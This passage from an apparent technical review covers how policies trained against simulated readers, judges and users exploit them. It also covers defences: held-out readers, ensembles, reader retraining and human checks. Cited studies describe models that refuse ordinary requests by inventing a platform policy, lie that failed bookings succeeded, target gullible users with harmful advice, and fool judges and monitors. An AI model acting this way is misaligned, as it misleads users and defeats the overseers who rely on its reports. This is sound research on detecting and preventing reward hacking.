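Fitting one of the 2022 formulas to such data is reasonable near the peak but not far beyond it, because both formulas eventually fall without limit, whereas a share of false beliefs can't exceed 100%. A reader used to help choose the checkpoint no longer counts as held out. The best of 20 noisy scores is partly luck, so the chosen checkpoint needs to be tested on new conversations and with another measure.

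### When both readers make the same mistake

Using a stronger reader as the gold measure is cheap, but it has a blind spot that more checkpoints won't remove. Split each reader's error into a part C that both readers share and a part of its own:

weak reader's score = T + C + E₁

strong reader's score = T + C + E₂

T is again the text's real effect on people. The gap between the two lines is E₁ − E₂, which doesn't depend on C. Suppose the seller picks up a habit that lowers T by 1 and raises C by 3. Both scores rise by 2 and the gap doesn't change, even though people are worse informed.

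In the second half of Liu and colleagues' study, the small judges reasoned before scoring, and the gold score no longer collapsed. It rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then rose sharply. On the usual plot this would count as a success. But when the researchers read the outputs of a model trained from Llama 3.1 8B, they found it refusing ordinary requests. Asked for an essay on habits for success, it claimed that a platform policy forbade writing essays, made up the text of that policy and added a note praising its own refusal. It did the same in all of the roughly 100 outputs they inspected. The gold judge kept giving high scores even after the researchers rewrote its prompt to warn against this trick.

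The small judges had learned by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning. Judges trained without this imitation produced the familiar fall in the gold score, even though one of them agreed with the gold judge about as well on ordinary texts (85.1 against 85.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement). One plausible explanation is that the imitation passed on the gold judge's weaknesses, so a policy that learned to fool the small judge could also fool the gold judge. But the policy also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On a creative writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

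Gao and colleagues listed this problem among their limitations. Their curves measure the distance between a proxy and the gold labels, but not between those labels and what people want. They also noted that reward models' errors may be correlated. Simulated readers probably share many errors too, because they learn from much of the same text. For example, both simulated readers would probably count the airport clause as a disclosure, and only the line for people would show that most buyers still think the street is quiet.

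## Testing against held-out reader models

A second simulated reader can expose some of the first reader's mistakes, though not those they share. The test runs a held-out reader, which training never used, on texts that the policy has already produced. The held-out reader estimates what the buyer believes after each text, and a program compares its estimates with the training reader's. If the gap between the two grows during the training run, the policy may have learned something that works only on the training reader.

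### Measuring the gap

Two readers usually differ before training begins, so the useful number is how much the gap has grown:

growth = (Hₜ − Rₜ) − (H₀ − R₀)

R is the share of facts on which the training reader reports a false belief, and H is the same share for the held-out reader. Suppose R falls from 42% to 15% and then to 6%, while H falls from 46% to 24% and then rises to 33%. The gap is 4 points for the starting policy, and it has grown by 5 points at the middle checkpoint and by 23 at the last. The middle checkpoint is not very worrying, because both readers report fewer false beliefs than at the start. At the last checkpoint the held-out reader reports more false beliefs than at the middle one, which is a much worse sign.

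*BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, used the same kind of subtraction on judges. On one type of task, a Claude judge labeled 15 of 60 runs by Claude Opus 4.6 as reward hacking, while a GPT judge labeled 22. The Claude judge may favor models from its own family, or it may be more lenient in general. To separate these explanations, the researchers measured the gap between the judges on agents from neither family, then looked at how that gap changed on agents from each judge's own family.

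An average can also hide a small group of bad conversations. One measure in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers only cases where the training reward rose relative to the model before reinforcement learning. A judge not used in training then determines how many of these outputs are hacks. For the house task, a researcher could take the conversations in which the training reader reports fewer false beliefs than it did with the starting policy, and count how often the held-out reader reports more.

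Some experiments allow a cleaner test because the researchers know what the loopholes are and can remove them. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) calls an output hacked if it earns the reward while a loophole exists and fails once the loophole is gone. Nobody can remove an unknown quirk from a simulated reader, so a held-out reader, which has its own quirks, serves as a substitute for a version without that quirk.

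### An agent that overfit its simulated customer

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on customer service agents. A language model plays the customer, using a description of what the customer wants. The agent talks to the customer and uses tools to change a company database, for example to book a flight. A program compares the database with the correct final version and rewards each action for bringing it closer. If the database starts with four differences and an action removes one, the reward is 0.25.

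Zeng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a subset of their tasks, without first fine-tuning it on sample conversations. They did two training runs, both with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. In one run, the customer's temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, was 0.1, so it nearly always used its most probable phrasing. In the other, it was 1.0, which made the phrasing more varied. They then tested the two resulting agents on an established customer service benchmark, once with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer and once with GPT-4.1, which was not used in training either agent.

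The agent trained at the low temperature earned more reward and earned it sooner. It kept its high benchmark scores when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, but with GPT-4.1 as the customer, its scores rose and then fell, dropping sharply in the retail tasks after a peak around steps 600 to 700. The agent trained at the high temperature held steady or improved with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the low-temperature agent.

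Someone who looked only at the training reward, or tested only on the familiar simulator, would have picked the wrong agent. This is good evidence for testing on an unseen model, but weaker evidence that the agent exploited the simulator. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent learned phrasings that got extra hints or favorable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2, but they infer this from the curves. The same curves could appear without exploitation, because a simulated customer who always talks the same way is easier to serve and gives the agent less varied practice.

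The reward here was based on task success rather than a reader's beliefs. The simulator supplied the customer's side of the conversation but did not score the agent, so its role was closer to the simulated buyer's than to the reader's. When the agent scored well with DeepSeek-V3.2, it had changed the database correctly, but it lost the ability to do so with a different customer. By contrast, a seller that exploits a simulated reader may never have informed anyone. GPT-4.1 is also another model, so the experiment doesn't show how either agent would do with people.

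The paper's main result would also benefit from this test. The best agent's overall success rate of 79.5% comes from conversations with DeepSeek-V3.2, which also played the customer during the agent's training, while several of the rival scores come from conversations with GPT-4.1. The agent was trained at temperature 1.0, which held up well in the smaller experiment, so the 79.5% figure may be sound.

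### Tricks that worked less well on another judge

In the dialogue experiment by Gandhi and colleagues, the policy learned to score well with the judge by writing very long replies, repeating itself needlessly and putting alternatives in parentheses. The judge was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the same model that the policy started from. All of these tricks were less effective on Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers had kept out of training because of its cost and rate limits. They give no figures for the difference.

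The two judges had agreed on ordinary replies but diverged once the policy had trained against one of them, and the held-out test depends on this divergence. But Opus differs from the small judge in both family and size, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered. It also doesn't show that Opus is hard to fool, because no policy had trained against it.

Gandhi and colleagues also used a check that needed no second judge. They measured the average log probability that each model gave to what people had actually said next. It was −3.56 before training. After training against the judge, it fell to −4.4, and to −10.2 for the version that reasoned before answering, which had earned the higher reward. This check works when there is a record of what people did. For a deception reward, the equivalent record would be people's answers about what they believed.

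### Can the policy predict its simulator?

A different diagnostic tests whether the policy has learned what its simulator scores highly. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained a model to write strategies for actors in simulated rule systems, such as an airline's ticketing conditions. The simulator, Gemini 3 Flash, translated each strategy into actions from a fixed list, worked out the consequences and computed a score. A high score could mean that the strategy exploited a gap in the rules, or only that the simulator misjudged it.

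They collected 441 pairs of strategies from 32 environments based on real regulations. Both strategies in a pair answered the same prompt and came from the same stage of training, but only one had earned points. The policy model had to predict which one the scoring system would rate higher, once with each strategy shown first, for 882 calls in total. It was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It mostly favored the strategy shown first, picking it 66.0% of the time when it had earned points and 58.5% of the time when it hadn't.

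Liu, Mou and colleagues take this as evidence that the strategies are not simply the result of hacking the simulator's preferences. It does count against one possibility, a policy that has a good model of its simulator and can put that knowledge to use when asked. (A policy might also have such knowledge and fail to use it in answer to a question.) It says little about exploitation in general, for three reasons:

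- A policy can pick up an exploit without modeling the simulator, so it needn't recognize a winning text when it sees one.
- Both strategies in a pair came from the same stage of training. If the policy had put the same exploit into nearly everything it wrote by then, both would contain it, and the pair would differ only in other respects.
- A policy that understood the rules should be able to predict a simulator that applies them faithfully. Failure to predict is therefore as awkward for the claim that the policy understands the rules as for the claim that it understands the simulator.

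If the policy had predicted the simulator well, the result would also have been ambiguous, because knowing the rules and knowing the simulator's quirks would both help. Scoring the same strategies with a second simulator would be a more direct test. The paper lists alternative reward models among what it did not test.

In a separate test, the researchers had people check whether the simulator had interpreted 64 strategies correctly. Two annotators judged each strategy, and 89.8% of their 128 judgments accepted the recorded actions as a reasonable reading. Both annotators accepted the reading for all 18 strategies where the simulator had recorded no action, but for only 73.9% of the 46 where it had recorded some. The sample covered early, middle and late training, which is a sensible way to catch a simulator that gets worse under optimization pressure, but the published results pool the three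 stages. The annotators also didn't see the consequences or the score, so they couldn't have caught errors in those steps.

### When readers share their errors

The main objection to held-out readers is that language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly, and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong option:

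| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Choosing a model from a different company helps less than one might hope. On HELM, the rate of agreement was only 2.2 points higher when two models shared a company, but about 13.5 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Company and architecture mattered more on Hugging Face, where sharing a company added 6.6 points and sharing an architecture added 7.6. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

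Their third dataset is closer to a simulated reader's job, because human judgment is its only answer key. Twenty models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the pairs by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors, measured as differences from the human ratings, correlated at about 0.65. Some of that correlation may come from the human ratings, since an odd human rating affects both models' errors.

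If two simulated readers had errors this similar, the gap between them would reveal only a small part of the problem. Assume, as in the earlier examples, that errors follow a bell curve and are independent of a text's real effect, and that both readers' errors vary equally. Call the correlation between the errors ρ. When training selects texts on which the first reader is wrong by some amount, the second reader is on average wrong by ρ times as much in the same direction, so

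expected gap = (1 − ρ) × training reader's error

If the two readers' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.65, then when the training reader overstates the share of true beliefs by 20 points, the held-out reader would overstate it by 13 on average, leaving a gap of only 7 points. A researcher who knew ρ could divide the gap by 0.35 to estimate the training reader's full error, but the correlation measured on ordinary texts may not hold for texts that training has made unusual.

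Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) state in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that a held-out judge is not enough. They had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to exam questions without an answer key. The more a model's mistakes resembled the judge's own, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this, since a good model resembles a good judge, but with accuracy held constant the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%).

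The same study compared 130 models and found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, even when the models come from different developers. A stronger held-out reader may therefore share a larger fraction of its mistakes with the training reader, but it may still be the better choice because it makes fewer mistakes. For example, two readers that are each right 80% of the time and err independently are both wrong on 4% of facts, while two that are each right 95% of the time and share half of their errors are both wrong on 2.5%.

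All of these numbers come from exam questions, graded answers and résumés, not from readers reporting what someone else believes. Two models may share a false belief about chemistry because they learned it from the same text, but they can't have learned facts about an invented house. They could still share a way of interpreting language, such as treating any mention of a noise contour as full disclosure. Whether such errors overlap more or less than errors of knowledge is an open question. Judges' weaknesses did carry over in at least one case, where the policy trained by Liu, Yu and colleagues also fooled GPT-4.1.

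### What agreement and disagreement are worth

Suppose that late in training, the training reader reports in 1,000 conversations that the buyer knows the street is noisy. In 600 of them buyers really do know, and in the other 400 the seller has exploited the reader and buyers think the street is quiet. The held-out reader recognizes 95% of the real disclosures, but it makes the same mistake as the training reader in 60% of the exploits. The counts are invented:

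| Held-out reader reports | Buyers know it's noisy | Buyers think it's quiet | Share of buyers misinformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Noisy" (agrees) | 570 | 240 | 30% |
| "Quiet" (disagrees) | 30 | 160 | 84% |

Without the held-out reader, a researcher would estimate that 40% of these buyers are misinformed. Agreement between the readers lowers that estimate only to 30%, while disagreement raises it to 84%. If the held-out reader fell for just 10% of the exploits, agreement would lower the estimate to about 7%, making it strong evidence that a buyer was not misinformed. Agreement is therefore more informative the more the readers' errors differ, but nobody has measured how much they differ for belief reports.

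Disagreement is strong evidence only if the held-out reader seldom misses a real disclosure. If it recognized 70% of them instead of 95%, 180 informed buyers would fall in the second row, and the share misinformed there would be 47%, not much more than before. A researcher can check this in advance by giving the held-out reader plain statements such as "The street is loud at night." It is harder to rule out that training taught the seller an honest but unfamiliar style that the held-out reader misreads. Conversations on which the readers disagree are therefore the best ones to show people.

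High agreement between judges is easy to get. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what happens when training rewards misbehavior, repeated four of its measurements with judges from other model families. Agreement beyond chance was between 0.88 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect, and the comparisons between models came out the same. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on one judge's idiosyncrasies, but this agreement can't show that the judges are right, particularly since the original and replacement judges had the same instructions.

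### Choosing a held-out reader and keeping it held out

The held-out reader should come from a different model family than the training reader, and preferably a different one than the policy, because Goel and colleagues found that judges favor models similar to themselves. A family name is only a rough guide to similarity, as the Google and Writer models show. Researchers can directly check how much two readers' errors overlap by using a few hundred facts with human answers.

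Kim and colleagues' measure doesn't work for this, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same. Goel and colleagues build on one that does:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two readers agree on a fact when both are right or both are wrong. If each reader matches people on 90% of facts and their errors are independent, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of facts. If they actually agree on 92%, κ is (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. Both are then wrong on 6% of facts, compared with 1% if their errors were independent, so each reader shares 60% of its mistakes with the other, as in the table above.

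One can also look for shared weaknesses before training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) gave judges strings that contain no answer, on 471 problems, and recorded how often each judge accepted them as correct. One Qwen model accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of the problems and "True" on 0.4%, and never accepted the other strings. The researchers did not train a policy against this model because the strings would so rarely have earned a reward. (The paper uses "held-out judge" differently, for a judge that a policy does later train against.) For the house task, one could test readers on messages that sound like disclosures but disclose nothing, and avoid pairing two readers that fall for the same messages.

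The wording of the question should differ too, since the same wording may lead two readers to make the same mistake. If the training reader is asked whether the buyer believes the neighborhood is quiet, the held-out reader could be asked how likely the buyer thinks it is that traffic or planes would wake her. But changing both the model and the question makes a gap between the two readers' results hard to interpret. Running the old model with the new question, and the new model with the old question, shows which change caused the gap.

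Finally, the held-out score must not influence the training run. If the retail curve in Zeng and colleagues' experiment were used to select the agent from step 650, GPT-4.1 would no longer be held out, even though that agent may well be the best. The selected agent's score would also be biased, partly because of luck. If 20 equally good checkpoints each have a true false-belief rate of 20%, and each one's score rests on 200 independent conversations, the best-scoring checkpoint will on average appear about 5 percentage points better than it is. Scoring the selected checkpoint again on new conversations removes this part of the bias.

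Choosing policies by their held-out score can favor those that exploit the held-out reader's own quirks. Choosing among 20 checkpoints applies little of this pressure, but a team that also compares ten learning rates and five reward prompts by the same score is choosing among 1,000 policies. The held-out score has then become a training signal, even though the team never computed an update from it. A team that uses a second reader to make such choices needs a third reader, from a third model family, that stays unused until the policy is final.

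## Training against several readers, and retraining the reader

A team can put a second or third reader into the training reward instead of saving it for tests. A phrase that fools only one reader then gets a lower reward, because the others still report a false belief. This helps more when the readers make different mistakes. The team can also retrain the reader on texts that have fooled it.

### Three ways to combine readers

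Each reader gives a text its own reward. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to turn several rewards into one:

- the mean
- the worst case, which is the lowest of the rewards
- the mean minus λ times the variance across readers, where λ sets how much disagreement counts

Take the noisy street again, with the same reward as before: the chance of a visit, minus 0.5 for a reported false belief. Three readers now score each reply, and λ is 2. The numbers are invented:

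| Seller's reply | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C | Mean | Worst case | Mean less disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says the street is noisy | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Praises the bakery | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Praises the bakery in words that trip up reader A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Says the street is noisy in words that reader B misreads | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.13 | −0.20 | 0.02 |
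| Praises the bakery in words that trip up all three | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With reader A alone, the exploit in the third row would earn 0.7, compared with 0.3 for the frank reply. Taking the mean across readers cuts the exploit's reward to 0.37, which is still more than the frank reply earns. If only one reader is fooled, the mean would favor the frank reply only with six or more readers. Under the worst-case rule, the seller gains nothing by fooling reader A.

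The rule that subtracts disagreement also favors frankness here, but only because λ is large enough. If λ were 0.5, the value that worked best for Coste and colleagues when they picked the best of many answers, the exploit would score 0.34, more than frankness. The right λ depends on the scale of the rewards, so a value that works for one task may fail in another.

A drawback of this caution is that all three rules score the honest reply that reader B misreads below the plain bakery evasion, and the worst-case rule lowers its score the most. That might push the seller toward plain statements that every reader recognizes, which would be good. None of the rules helps when all three readers make the same mistake.

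When there are several facts, a designer should take the worst case across readers for each fact separately, then add the results. Suppose there are two readers, and the seller has planted false beliefs about the noise and the backyard. One phrase hides the first false belief from reader A, and another hides the second from reader B. Each reader then reports one false belief, so the highest total from either reader is one. Taking the worst case for each fact gives the correct total of two.

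### Listeners that were too sure of themselves

In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, Wang, White and colleagues (2021) tried a population of listeners in a reference game with three pictures of simple colored shapes, where guessing succeeds 33% of the time. They first trained listeners on correct captions such as "blue circle", then froze one listener and trained a speaker to maximize the probability that listener gave to the target. They also tested each speaker with a listener trained separately on other games.

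In one version, the speaker could use only the 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) that occur in the captions. In the other, it could use all 51,000 or so tokens of GPT-2, an early language model. These are the success rates, averaged over ten runs:

| Vocabulary | Training listener, familiar games | Training listener, new games | Held-out listener, familiar games | Held-out listener, new games | Speaker's tokens that occur in captions |
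|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 99% | 90% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| 51,000 tokens | 98% | 94% | 37% | 36% | 1% |

With the large vocabulary, the speaker did very well in new games with its own listener but little better than chance with another. Even with 15 tokens, its performance in new games fell 10 points when the listener changed. Testing on new conversations with the same kind of reader, as Abdulhai and colleagues did for their trained seller, could miss a failure like this.

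Wang and colleagues traced the failure to overconfidence. They measured how uncertain listeners were about three sorts of message: real captions, messages with about half their tokens from captions, and messages with no tokens from captions. A good listener would be confident about the real captions and uncertain about the messages with no caption tokens, but the single listener was very confident about those too. With a vocabulary of 51,000 tokens, the speaker can produce a huge number of strings that were not in the listener's training data, and some of them happen to make the listener confident in the right picture.

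The study compared two remedies that average the probabilities from several listeners. An ensemble consists of separately trained listeners, each with its own data and random starting point. A dropout population is one listener run several times, with a different random 10% of its units switched off each time. The ensemble's predictions on nonsense were uncertain, but the dropout population's were about as overconfident as the single listener's.

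The ensemble works because its listeners are confident about different pictures. Suppose a nonsense message leads one of ten listeners to assign the target a probability of 98%, while the other nine favor pictures at random. The average probability for the target is then only about 40%. A plain description that leads all ten to assign the target 95% receives a much higher reward.

The researchers trained speakers with populations of 1, 10, 20 and 30 listeners. As the population grew, the performance gap between training and held-out listeners closed, while extra dropout passes did not close it. With 30 listeners, the share of the speaker's tokens that occur in captions rose from 1%, but only to 48%. No people played the game, and the held-out listeners were networks of the same design as the training listeners, so success with them doesn't show that a person would understand the messages.

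These speakers also had more opportunity to drift than a seller in the house task. They started without any English, and training passed gradients through the listener, so each update could use the listener's parameters to raise the score. A seller trained with PPO starts out fluent and learns only from the score. Overconfidence is still a concern there, because the reader in the house study answers only yes or no, which leaves no way to express uncertainty. Averaging the answers of several such readers would at least give a belief between 0 and 1 that reflects their disagreement.

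### What reward-model ensembles achieved

Coste and colleagues tested their three rules in the setting Gao and colleagues had used, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

When used to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers, all three rules beat a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, selecting by the mean still led to overoptimization, but the two cautious rules avoided it. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Combining them with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without a noticeable loss of performance. A KL penalty alone needed a weight of 0.2 to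 prevent overoptimization, and it reduced performance considerably.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results and found out why. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. This let them build some ensembles from models with different pretraining and others from models that differed only in the random seed used in fine-tuning.

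All of these reward models did about equally well on ordinary test data. They differed when scoring answers that one of them had rated highest among many. Reward models with the same pretraining as that one also overrated these answers, while those with different pretraining rated them significantly lower. This is likely because fine-tuning builds on features learned in pretraining, so reward models that share those features tend to score unfamiliar text similarly.

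On summaries chosen as the best of many, the average single reward model achieved a win rate of 85.3% over the original policy. Ensembles that shared pretraining achieved 87.3%, and ensembles with different pretraining achieved 90%. (A larger reward model judged the wins, and it had learned from the same preference data.)

But some exploits worked on every member:

- Training for helpfulness produced lists. About 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, against roughly half of the outputs after training with the ensemble.
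- Training for good summaries doubled their length and also doubled how much they copied from the source.
- Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and less specific, with fewer numbers.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the policy moves to producing texts far from anything in the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They also found little difference between the rules for combining scores, though taking the lowest score did somewhat worse overall.

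For a deception reward, an ensemble of models from different companies is better than one model asked the belief question in three different ways, which would vary only the prompt. Models from different companies still make some of the same errors.

### How many readers an ensemble is worth

If each of J readers has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two readers' errors is ρ, the mean of their reports has the error variance

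σ² × (1/J + (1 − 1/J) × ρ)

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use this formula to study what a search can exploit. It also extends the earlier best-of-100 example, with a variance of 1 for both the real effect and the reader's error. The table gives the winner's average real effect, once for independent errors and once for a correlation of 0.65, roughly what Kim and colleagues found for models that rated résumés:

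| Readers averaged | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 2.17 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 2.39 | 1.93 |
| Any number | up to 2.51 | up to 1.95 |

When readers' errors are correlated, three readers provide most of the improvement that any number could. Even a thousand such readers would be equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Afrin and Shihab measured a similar effect on real models, where four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

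They also prove that, as in the earlier example with a weak and a strong reader, disagreement can't reveal an error that all judges share. Subtracting disagreement therefore penalizes errors that only some readers make, which averaging already dilutes, but not shared errors. Detecting those requires evidence from outside the ensemble.

In their own small comparison of rules, a weak model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school math problems, and five judges chose among them. The best single judge picked a correct answer for 7.5% of the problems, and the plain mean of the judges' scores did so for 10.0%. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the problems. None of the other rules was measurably better than the mean, but correct answers were so rare that the test could easily have missed a real difference.

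*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a proof that explains why averaging helps. When the proxy is closer to the true reward, more of the policy's gain on the proxy carries over to the true reward. Shared errors limit how close an average can get to the true reward.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school math using an ensemble of four evaluators from four model families. The reward was the average log probability that the evaluators gave to "Yes" when judging a solution. Accuracy improved at first, then declined while the reward kept rising. This is especially discouraging because averaging logs is more cautious than averaging probabilities. Three evaluators at 90% and one at 1% have an ordinary mean of 68%, but averaging their logs gives the equivalent of 29%. However, one of the evaluators was the model being trained, so the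 ensemble was not fully independent of it.

### One exploit for each reader

Using readers with completely different quirks doesn't prevent exploitation either, because a long message has room for several exploits. Suppose the seller praises the bakery and can add one phrase that exploits reader A's quirk, another for B and a third for C. Under the mean, the reward rises with each phrase, from 0.20 to 0.37, 0.53 and 0.70, so the seller can learn them one at a time. The rule that subtracts disagreement also rewards each added phrase when λ is 2. Under the worst-case rule, the first two phrases add nothing to the reward, so training has to find all three at once. If each phrase appears by chance in 1 of every 1,000 texts, independently of the others, all three appear together in one text in a billion.

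A team might save money by drawing one reader at random for each conversation. If the seller can't identify the reader, its expected reward is the same as under the mean. If it can, it needs only the phrase for that reader and can earn 0.70 every time. The buyer's writing style could reveal the reader if the same model plays both buyer and reader.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a policy can learn this kind of targeting. They trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model plays a therapist and sees a short profile of each user. Most users rate good advice highly, but some reward the model for encouraging harmful behavior. The model can identify these gameable users only from hints in the profile, such as a remark that the user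 believes the chatbot's advice is infallible.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them and treated everyone else properly. In one pair of test cases, a restaurant owner has yelled at his staff and his wife, and the two profiles differ only in his character traits. The model praised the independent version of him for facing his anger, but told the gullible version that his staff and family were weak.

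This barely changes average scores. If the targeted conversations are 2% of the total and a held-out reader's gap grows by 50 points in those alone, the overall gap grows by one point. Standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) also showed no difference from the original model in the 2% experiment.

Williams and colleagues also let GPT-4o-mini veto conversations it considered harmful before the policy could learn from them. A veto resembles the worst-case rule, since one negative judgment is enough to exclude a conversation. The veto helped in some settings. In a booking task, the model had learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through. With the veto, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, which the vetoing model often missed. Mixing safety data into the training set, at up to 75% of the examples, did little to stop the harmful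 advice in the therapy setting.

The rewards here were approval ratings rather than reported beliefs, and the profiles gave fairly explicit cues. A deception reward is harder to exploit if every reader scores every conversation and a separate model plays the buyer. Later work, from 2026, tries to make the simulated users more realistic.

### Retraining on texts that fooled the reader

The most direct way to repair the reader is to add texts that fool it, called adversarial examples, to its training data. For the house task, a team could take messages from late in training, ask people what they believe after reading them, and fine-tune the reader to predict those answers. If "I must disclose" has become an exploit, the new data should include honest messages that open with the same phrase. Otherwise the reader may learn to treat the phrase as a sign of evasion.

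Each round fixes only the exploits the seller has already found. A seller that can no longer use "I must disclose" may move on to "to be fully transparent". Pooling the data from all rounds and restarting the policy each time helps but doesn't end the problem, as Wolf and colleagues found with reward models. A stronger model could supply the answers more cheaply than people, but the repaired reader would also learn that model's mistakes.

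Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, retrained the simulated user instead. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the user's side of recorded conversations, froze it and trained a smaller assistant against it. The table gives the averages of three runs:

| Assistant's training | Math tutoring, accuracy | Document editing, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
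| None | 82.3% | 32.2 |
| On fixed conversation logs | 85.0% | 33.8 |
| With an off-the-shelf simulated user | 89.3% | 26.1 |
| With the retrained simulated user | 91.5% | 34.6 |

Training with the off-the-shelf simulated user made the editing assistant worse than it had been without training. The researchers report that such simulators accept poor work and leak the correct answer, which is in their instructions. An assistant that learned to rely on these leaks would do badly with a user that doesn't leak the answer. Training with the retrained simulator reversed the decline.

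The main text describes the retraining data as real human conversations, but according to the appendix, a large Qwen model played the user in them. The same model played the user in the final evaluation. The experiment therefore shows that an assistant does better with one simulator after training with an imitation of it, but not that the assistant would do better with people.

Wang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how far the simulator's errors can distort an assistant's measured performance. If the simulated user's behavior differs from a real user's by δ in each round, the limit after H rounds is proportional to δ × H(H + 1)/2. The factor H(H + 1)/2 is 28 after seven rounds and 55 after ten. It grows faster than the number of rounds because an odd early reply changes the rest of the conversation. The actual distortion may be much smaller than the limit. In the house task, this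 applies more to the simulated buyer, whose replies steer the conversation, than to the reader, which only reports on it.

### Simulators that pass for people

In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used real human data to train an 8-billion-parameter model to write what a particular person would say next, in chats with an AI or on Reddit. A much larger judge model received the person's history, their real reply and the simulated one. It rated from 1 to 7 how likely the simulated reply was to be the real one, and this rating was the reward.

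In early runs, the simulator learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones. The researchers treated this as reward hacking and stopped rewarding any rating above 5. They then showed 360 people pairs of replies, one real and one simulated, and asked them to pick the real one. In the chats, people chose the simulated reply 57% of the time, up from 49% before this training. On Reddit, the figure rose from 41% to 50%.

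A perfect imitation would score 50%, so the 57% may mean that the simulator still exaggerates whatever makes a reply look human, and that this exaggeration fools people as well as the judge. The researchers warn that a simulator may learn to exploit its judge's blind spots instead of becoming humanlike, and their human test only partly addresses this concern. They also did not train an assistant against the finished simulator, so they don't show whether the simulator would be harder to exploit.

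A simulated reader can also write like a person without understanding a text as a person would. For example, a simulated buyer could write short, grumpy, convincing messages and still know exactly what a 65 dB DNL contour is. The reader therefore needs training on what people believe after reading a text. A program can score the reader by comparing its reported probability with the share of people who held the belief. This avoids using a model judge, which the training could exploit, but it requires many human answers.

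### The cost of repair

If a team asks each reader about five facts before and after every conversation, using three readers takes 30 questions per conversation instead of 10. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists kinds of ensemble that need less computation, such as several small output layers on one shared model, but notes that ensembles often still add training or inference overhead. Readers that share most of a model would probably also make most of the same errors.

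Fine-tuning the reader takes relatively little compute. In the study of calibrated training, retraining the simulator took less than an hour per task on 8 processors, while training the assistant took 4 to 8 hours on 32. A team that restarts its seller after every repair to the reader repeats the larger training run each time. The team also needs new human answers each round, which means 3,000 readings if ten people read each of 300 messages.

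Retraining the reader also creates a regress. A judge is used to train the simulator, which is then used to train the seller, and each model can learn to exploit the one that scores it. A stronger judge moves the problem up a level, because somebody still has to check that judge against people. If the team uses a held-out reader to find exploits for retraining, that reader is no longer held out. The same applies to human answers, so the team has to set aside some that never go into the reader's training data, preferably answers about messages from the newly trained seller.

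## Human spot checks

A human spot check measures what people believe after they read a sample of the policy's texts. People's answers can reveal mistakes that all the reader models make. In several experiments, researchers trained a model with a simulated reader or user and then tested the result on people. None of these experiments both penalized false beliefs and kept training until the reader failed, so they are only indirect evidence about deception rewards.

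### Forecasts from a paragraph

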